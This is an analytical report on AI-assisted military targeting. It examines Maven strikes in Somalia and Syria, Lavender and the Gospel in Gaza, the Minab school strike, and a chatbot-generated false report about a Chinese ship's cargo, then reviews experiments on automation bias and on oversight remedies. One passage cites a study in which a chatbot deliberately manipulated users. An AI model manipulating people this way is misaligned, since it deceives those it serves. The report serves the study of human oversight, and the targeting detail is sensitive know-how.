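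These changes came nine months before Maven, so they affected all of the second period but only the end of the first. They would probably have led to more strikes, and more civilian deaths per strike, even without Maven. Amnesty International said in 2019 that the United States had tripled its strikes in Somalia since 2016. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports US Africa Command's own counts of 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, which suggests that much of the increase came before Maven arrived in December 2017.

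To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with other strikes under the same rules in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and it may not know. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that this round of strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. Without knowing that, a military can't calculate how often its software is wrong or how often its reviewers catch the errors.

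The same gap weakens the case for Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali data neither support this claim nor rule it out. Maven could have made each strike a little safer for civilians while the looser rules more than offset the gain.

The dataset is disputed and includes alleged strikes that the US military has not confirmed. Africa Command said in 2019 that the armed group al-Shabaab had coerced residents into making false claims and had circulated old or doctored footage. Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* quotes General Stephen Townsend, who later led the command, as calling Airwars' assertions "often unsupported by fact" in 2017. The comparison between the two periods would hold if errors of this kind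 were constant, but not if people reported strikes more or less thoroughly after 2017.

Totals also don't show how a detection becomes a strike. Shabibi describes a case from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the passengers were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm.

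Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection contained no information about who was inside. Someone had to conclude that they were a threat, and no public record explains how the commander did so. The account of the detection comes from Manson's book, and the other details come mostly from what Barakat told NPR, the American public broadcaster. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

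### Lavender and the Gospel

In November 2023, the Israeli military's website described one of its targeting systems, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), as a tool that extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. An agreement rate, even a perfect one, does not prove that the analyst checked the recommendation.

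Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures.

A system called Lavender is more controversial because it reportedly marks people. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an article about it by Yuval Abraham, based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people.

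About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The military then let units adopt Lavender's lists. One officer told +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The military asked staff to treat a mark by Lavender more or less as an order and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind it.

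If the numbers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marks were wrong. Checking for a man's voice would catch only the women among them. It would miss, for example, a man who had the same name as a fighter or had inherited a fighter's phone. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

The sample gave commanders an error rate, which is more than Africa Command seems to have had. But it measured that rate at one setting, and +972's sources said commanders kept changing the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When they loosened it, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken before such a change can't establish how accurate the list was afterwards. The sample also checked only whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether the law allowed an attack on that person, at home, at that hour.

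The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described what +972 called Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm. The two accounts differ on facts that outsiders can't check. However, the Guardian pointed to a 2023 talk by an officer who led AI work at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, about using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 war. The talk is hard to reconcile with the broadest part of the denial, that the military doesn't use AI to identify operatives.

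In December 2024 The Washington Post reported, based largely on accounts from current and former Israeli soldiers and officials, that the military had once required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and had reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation. The military replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

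#### Rules or haste

The best-known detail, the figure of 20 seconds, suggests that careless operators were the problem, but another view is that the rules mattered more. Those rules covered how high a score and how much confirmation commanders required, and how many civilians the military thought an officer could lawfully put at risk. +972's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from military records and more than 100 interviews, that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said it still followed the law.

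Suppose officers order ten strikes on people whom the software marked, each strike kills 15 bystanders, and one of the ten marks is wrong. The strikes kill 151 civilians, including the person marked in error. A perfect reviewer would prevent the wrong strike and save 16 of them, about 11 percent. If the army instead kept the careless reviewer but limited bystander deaths to five per strike, 51 civilians would die, about two-thirds fewer. The numbers are invented, and 15 was reportedly a limit, not an average, but the result holds widely. Better identification saves only some bystanders when the rules allow a strike on a correctly identified target to kill many of them.

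This view needs two qualifications. A permissive rule does much more damage when applied to a long list of targets, and by these accounts software supplied the list. Longer review could also catch problems other than mistaken identity. +972 reported that aircraft sometimes bombed a house at night after the target had left, because nobody had checked again. An officer with half an hour might have noticed that the target was gone, or checked how many children were in the house.

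Even so, the evidence suggests that the rules were the larger cause. Officers spent 20 seconds on a name because commanders had decided that a mark by Lavender needed little confirmation. If the accounts are right, most of the judgment took place when someone chose the threshold, the sample and the number of acceptable deaths. A more conscientious officer would have had to go against those choices to save most of the people who died.

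### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars, which identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees, records at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a death toll of at least 168, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives a toll of over 170.

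The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account of it comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to reporters for the Los Angeles Times article. Outsiders cannot check that account against the report. The officials described an accumulation of small failures.

#### From an old label to a recommended target

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the compound still shared a site, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The main American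 target database still classified the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a tool that was not connected to the target database, so American intelligence had the correction for more than six years without it reaching the people who choose targets.

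In late February 2026 the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, many of which staff had prepared beforehand. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Maven did in minutes much of the work of preparing and ranking such lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

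Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for the school, the military lawyers would have received a reasoned argument based on the old label. Nobody has reported whether that happened.

#### Who was checking

Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

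If this is accurate, staff at Central Command made an unusual kind of omission error. Skitka's students relied on an aid that was supposed to alert them and sometimes failed to. The staff seem to have relied on an alert that Maven was not required to give, and they may have counted the lack of one as a check even though it carried no information.

People reviewed the site several times over the years, and none of them corrected the database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports, citing former military officials, that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Here too, reviewers who shared the same outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new images.

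Two steps that might have brought in independent evidence were optional. One was vetting by outside intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable. The other was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the people living around a target and propose less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised concerns, though a map of civilian life around the base would presumably have shown the school.

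Using a Tomahawk removed another chance to stop the strike, because a ship's crew launches the missile at coordinates from far away. A pilot over the town might have seen children and held back.

#### The replies and the UN finding

Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strike. The leaked account also describes many human approvals, but none of them seems to have included a new check of the building.

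The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Airwars notes that by June it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. On 14 July President Trump told Fox News that probably nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon says the matter is still under investigation, although the officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

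A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another on the same day in the town of Lamerd amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment.

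The mission has a strong argument on feasibility. The building had stood in the same place for years, the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and an order in Washington caused the shortage of time.

#### Whether the software was at fault

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had maintained the target list over decades, and argued that AI probably would not have made the same mistake, since an internet search would have found the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure and not an AI malfunction. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

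The error began with people, who classified the site and failed to update its entry, just as people did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when no AI was involved. But according to the officials, Maven turned the old entry into a recommendation for the first day within minutes, and left some staff believing that software had checked for problems. A slower process might also have missed the error, but it would have given someone more time to ask about the football pitch.

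After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. The functions' usefulness depends on whether Maven compares the database with outside sources, such as recent images or public maps, because a search of the database alone would have found a consistent record of a naval facility.

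### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions.

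The claim that the ship was carrying nuclear components began with an analyst's query to a chatbot. The analyst gave it a mixture of classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. By the time officials looked at the evidence behind the report, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war".

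The second use of AI added no information about the ship, but it made the claim harder to recognize as a chatbot's answer. The analyst saw the claim in a chatbot's reply, and most people who use chatbots know that they sometimes invent things. In the report, it had the layout and tone of findings that trained analysts have weighed against their sources. Officials discovered that a chatbot had produced it only when they went back to the underlying intelligence, so the report evidently didn't make this clear.

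American intelligence standards require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are and to keep evidence separate from their own judgment. A chatbot's inference fits neither category, because the chatbot observed nothing and the inference isn't the analyst's judgment unless the analyst has checked it. Once the inference appears under "evidence" or "assessment" in a fluently rewritten report, a commander has no particular reason to ask whether the label is right.

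The format also made the claim harder to question. A finished report gives readers a conclusion without the analyst's question or the line of the manifest that led to the answer, both of which a chatbot transcript would show. Requesting them takes time that readers don't have when the ship is moving.

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. According to the account relayed in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), the ship's actual cargo is also unknown. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has explained which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew the identification was wrong. Campbell's headline puts most of the blame on the chatbot, but people wrote the query, sent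 the report and ordered the aircraft up.

People also stopped it, and The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. They had the advantage that aircraft can turn around, just as the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off. The sources do not indicate that the check was required, and one said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that experts quoted by CNN said the agencies have no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

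### What changed from hand to hand

In all of these accounts, a person had the right to authorize force, and none describes software releasing a weapon. The status of the machine's output or the old record changed as people passed it on.

| Case | Where the claim began | What people further along received | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha, 2019 | Detection of a vehicle | A target for helicopters | A book and a survivor |
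| Gaza, from 2023 | Score for a person | A name on an approved list | Anonymous officers; the military denies it |
| Minab, 2026 | Old database label | A recommended first-day target | Leaked findings |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot's reading of a manifest | A standard intelligence report | Four anonymous people |

The Somali comparison has no row because it contains no information about individual recommendations.

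At each handover, the next person usually received a shorter and more confident version of the claim. A score became a name, and a guess about cargo became a finding. The doubts stayed in a spreadsheet or a tool with no link to the database. The next person could also assume somebody had checked the claim because it had been passed on. An analyst's approval that meant "worth a look" could reach a commander as "confirmed" without anyone lying or exceeding their authority.

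The cases differ in who gave the output its authority. In Gaza, if +972's sources are right, commanders deliberately gave the lists more authority by letting units adopt them, knowing roughly how often they were wrong. At Minab, no one seems to have decided to trust the label. Each reviewer apparently left it unchanged, and Maven's recommendation made an old entry look current. In the case of the ship, one analyst's formatting was enough to give the output more authority.

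None of this requires AI, since a human clerk could have copied the embassy's old address into a folder just as confidently. But software can carry 1,000 old labels forward in a day, and it can write up a bad guess as neatly as a good one, so readers lose the warning that rough writing might have given them.

These accounts can't establish how often this happens. Reporters tend to hear about operations that kill children or nearly start wars, and officials leak for their own reasons, which may include shifting blame between their command and a contractor. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the Iran war. The public knows in detail about one mistaken identification among them. The Pentagon may not know of many more, because standard damage assessment doesn't check identifications.

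## Tests of ways to keep human approval a real decision

One remedy for automation bias is to have people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. An analyst who saw a recent satellite image of the school in Minab before reading its database entry might well have called it a school, but one who first read "military facility" had to notice that the image didn't fit.

### Judging before seeing the advice

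Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this remedy and two others like it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a habitual response at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others answered first and could revise after seeing them, waited 30 seconds for them, or had to click a button to see them. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

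| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on the meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI were still correct nearly twice as often on those meals. Across all the meals, forcing barely improved accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 percent of the time in the forcing designs.

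If those rates held for targets and the software were wrong in only 5 percent of its recommendations, forcing would catch about ten more of the 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and lose about 48 of the 950 correct ones. Forcing is then worth using if a strike on the wrong building is more than five times as bad as a missed target. Most people would accept that ratio if the wrong building were a furniture depot with a night shift inside, but it is harder to accept when the missed target is a missile launcher about to fire.

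Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, including the replacement, mainly people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited. The three designs did about equally well, so there is no reason from this experiment to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

Later results are mixed. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when they came first. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion. That supports having people judge first, although people who ignore a late summary will ignore it even when it is correct. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A plain warning at the right moment cut the share of manipulative recommendations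 they followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. People who also had to write a reply to the warning did no detectably better than people who got no warning, although groups of 30 are too small to reveal a modest benefit. *Who Does What?* also cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Regardless of these results, judging first has the advantage of leaving a record. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's own first judgment matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on that advice. If the imagery specialist wrote down "furniture depot" and changed it after seeing the score, the force could count such changes and check which were improvements. But an analyst who receives only flagged buildings already knows that the software flagged them, so the queue would have to include some unflagged buildings.

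### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a person check a recommendation or just make it more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions and found that written reasoning from the AI made them more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. *Who Does What?* cites a finding by Mark Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

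The experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* suggest the opposite. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers expected partial explanations to make people work out the rest for themselves. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

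The difference probably comes from how easily people can check the explanation. Anyone can add up the distances along a proposed path, but a paragraph about a pupil's needs is harder to verify. For the warehouse, a sentence such as "heavy vehicles and a fenced yard indicate ammunition storage" would be persuasive without helping the specialist check whether it is true. A link to the images and their dates would let the specialist see that the newest was three years old.

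Confidence scores have a similar record. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that in a diabetes-management task, showing the AI's confidence brought people's reliance on it closer to its accuracy, but with the designs tested, people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with and without a confidence prompt. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A score also can't reveal an error in the data behind it, so software that treated the old label on the Minab school as fact could have produced a high confidence score.

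### Accountability for accuracy

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated cockpit again to test whether students would check the aid more carefully if they expected to answer for the results. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have this effect.

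What reviewers are held accountable for therefore matters. If a headquarters asks its imagery specialists each evening how many folders they finished, it is holding them accountable for speed, whatever its regulations require. To hold them accountable for accuracy, it would have to find out which approvals were wrong.

A short session with students can't show how accountability works over months. Officers who expect blame for every wrong approval might check harder, but they might also reject anything doubtful or spend their time writing memos to protect themselves. Admiral Crowe objected to censuring the Vincennes's air-defence adviser on the grounds that a crew in battle can't check everything, and his objection applies here too.

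### Training and warnings

In an experiment with Bonnie Rosenblatt, also published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias before they flew. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, plausibly because a trained person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to be suspicious of when an alert is missing.

Letting people see an automated aid fail may work better than telling them that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. For some of them, the aid gave a few wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

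Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and told participants what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Stressing the AI's risk of error protected people from its biases better than stressing its accuracy, although both descriptions contained the same information. The specialist's screen might therefore work better if it showed "13 in 100 buildings like this are something else" instead of "0.87".

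Medicine has been trying for longer to train people out of biased thinking, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental-health professionals who learned about cognitive errors diagnosed written cases more accurately. But it also reports that medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies made no fewer errors in computer-based cases.

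Training reviewers on an AI's failures can also make them too suspicious of it. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes people who saw an AI adviser err and then turned to human advice, even when the AI was usually better. A force that trains reviewers this way should measure both how many wrong recommendations they catch afterwards and how many correct ones they reject.

### A second reviewer

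A second person could check each recommendation, but the check would need to be arranged carefully. In the cockpit experiment with Rosenblatt, students working in pairs were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

The gauges in that simulation were always right, so both members of each pair had independent evidence on the screen, but that was evidently not enough. Giving the second person only the independent evidence, without the label, the score or the first reviewer's verdict, might work better. A second specialist who received only a new photograph of the warehouse and the question "what is this building?" couldn't just agree with the software. Researchers could test this cheaply with the cockpit task or with satellite images.

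Two recent proposals would require a second check without going that far. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, suggests a "second pair of eyes" for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. It also suggests that a legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

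A non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. The old American target database involves no AI, and checking Maven's list against it would have wrongly confirmed that the school in Minab was a military facility. The rule would be stronger if it excluded any source that had supplied data to the recommending system, but it would also be harder to follow. If a drone needed half an hour over each building, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of flying, and some buildings are in places where a drone can't survive.

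### Known errors in the queue

A force can test its reviewers by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial.

Suppose a force adds 40 known errors to 1,000 real recommendations. The careful reviewer from the earlier example would catch about 32, and the random one about four. If the force also added 40 buildings it knows are ammunition stores, it could measure how often reviewers reject correct advice. The 80 extra cases would add 8 percent to the workload and would measure both kinds of mistake, which an agreement rate can't do.

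Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only one in 100 did. Reviewers whose software is wrong once in 200 flags are in a similar position, and planting errors would make mistakes more common. But reviewers might then catch a smaller share of errors in an ordinary week, when none are planted, than the test suggests.

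The result also depends on which errors the test's designers choose to plant. Planting a depot with furniture vans in the yard as a false target tests whether reviewers look at the yard. The force would have to plant a building whose database entry and older photographs agree but are both wrong, as at Minab, to learn whether reviewers would catch an outdated record.

A planted target could reach a real strike list. Software would have to remove every planted target before the validation board met, and a fault in it could get people killed. Using buildings from an old campaign, far outside the current theatre, would reduce the danger, though experienced reviewers might recognize them. No armed force appears to have published a trial of this method with targeting staff.

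### What people add to a machine

These remedies are meant to improve the combination of a person and a machine. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues measured how well such combinations perform, using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks that required choosing between set options, as approving a target does.

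The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, people were 81 percent accurate, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

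More capable AI hasn't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost all of them newer. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Results varied widely, and few of the experiments resembled targeting.

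In more than 95 percent of the 2024 systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the same arrangement armed forces promise. These results suggest that if targeting software becomes better than its reviewers at telling ammunition stores from furniture depots, human sign-off will make classifications worse on average.

That doesn't settle whether the sign-off is worth having, because an average counts every mistake equally. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a mediocre reviewer rejects 40 of those along with 90 correct ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 850, but the number of wrong buildings on the strike list also falls, from 100 to 60. The review does more good than harm if a wrong strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed one. A person's authorization also establishes who is responsible for the strike, which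 none of these experiments measured.

Dividing the work better might avoid the trade-off. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments could explain this result, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had set such a division in advance. In a targeting cell, software could compare thousands of images while the specialist checked the age of the records and telephoned someone who knew the town.

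### A minimum decision time

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the commission that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA pointed to the shrinking time for decisions. The button records that someone pressed it, so several proposals concern what should happen before and after the press.

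Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once. ARI argues that an operator without even a few seconds to decide can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

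Five seconds is a low minimum. One person could comply with it and still approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza took four times as long as it requires. The proposal also concerns engagements by autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't cover an analyst approving a list.

The laboratory evidence for making people wait before they approve is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues made people wait before they saw the advice, when all they could do was think about the meal in the task. A person who already has the advice may just wait for the approval button to work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) separates the effect of engaging with the task from the effect of waiting by comparing an AI assistant that unlocks once the user has engaged with one that unlocks after a similar time regardless.

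Delay can also kill the people a weapon is defending. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers five kilometres during a five-second delay, and ARI's exclusions account for this. But the British board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited in 2003, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado. Whether a delay is worth the risk depends on whether new information is likely to arrive during it. If the target is a warehouse, watching it with a drone for an afternoon would be far more useful than waiting a few seconds.

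### Records and labels

A log could record what the approver saw, including the score, the images they opened and the age of each source, and how long they spent. The article in The Cove proposes a similar record for each strike that AI recommended. It would include the model's name, its confidence, any warning about its training data and the checks that people made, and a higher headquarters would review the records together. According to an article in War on the Rocks, after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which would be impossible for a recommendation whose origin nobody could trace.

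The US military has said it can't find out which strikes used AI. Logs would at least make that possible, but they might do less to improve the decisions. A specialist who knows that the system records opened images can open each one for a second, so a log is more reliable for showing that someone skipped an image than for showing that they examined it.

Marking machine-made claims would address the case of the Chinese ship, where a chatbot's guess about the cargo became a standard intelligence report. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate that episode and the Minab strike. The senators want standards that keep AI-generated errors out of every distributed report. Labels can't guarantee that, but a mark beside the sentence about the cargo could have prompted an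 officer to ask for the manifest.

The plain warning in *AI Watchdog* offers some support for marking claims that rely on AI, since it changed what people did even though they rarely identified the manipulation themselves. But all the advice it warned about was bad, so the experiment can't show whether a mark would also turn people away from correct claims. Marks would stop being useful if they appeared on everything. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who stop responding to warnings that come too often, and AI may soon contribute to most of the sentences in an intelligence report.

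### Software that argues against the target

Software could also search for reasons to disqualify a target, such as a school website at the address, a new fence or children in recent images. The article in War on the Rocks proposes AI as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It argues that human review wasn't built for 1,000 strikes a day, or about one every 86 seconds, though several teams would work at once, so each could have longer. Palantir's additions to Maven after the Minab strike already do part of this.

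Such software can search sources that no reviewer has time to read, and at Minab an internet search would have found the school. But it may share the first system's errors, most obviously if both use the same database. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI agent from a different model family audit the agents that ran their analysis. The auditor and the other agents mostly agreed, but the researchers cautioned that models from different families may still make similar errors.

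A checker can also make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 wrong recommendations, leaving 20. A checker that independently catches half of those would leave ten. But if the reviewer relaxes because the checker exists and catches 50, then 25 wrong recommendations get through, more than with no checker. Some Central Command staff seem to have relied on a check that Maven wasn't required to make.

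The War on the Rocks article acknowledges that questioning a machine can use up the time it saves, and treats such objections as design requirements. One way to meet them would be to let the software flag problems but never display an all-clear. Reviewers would still notice when it flagged nothing, so the force would need to test the reviewers and the software together, with planted errors in the queue.

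| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Effect | Untested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, or a forced pause | Online experiments | More wrong advice caught, little overall gain | Trained staff and rare errors |
| Explanations and confidence scores | Experiments, meta-analyses | Mixed; written reasoning can increase misplaced trust | Links to dated evidence in targeting |
| Accountability for accuracy | Student cockpit experiment | Fewer omission and commission errors | Months of work under real blame |
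| Training and warnings | Laboratory and medical experiments | More checking, uneven effect on errors | How long it lasts; loss of correct advice |
| Second reviewer, same screen | Student cockpit experiment | No fewer errors | Professional targeting staff |
| Second reviewer, separate evidence | Calculation, past accidents | Should catch errors in shared records | Any controlled trial |
| Known errors in the queue | Airport practice, visual-search experiment | Measures what reviewers catch | Use in targeting; keeping fakes off strike lists |
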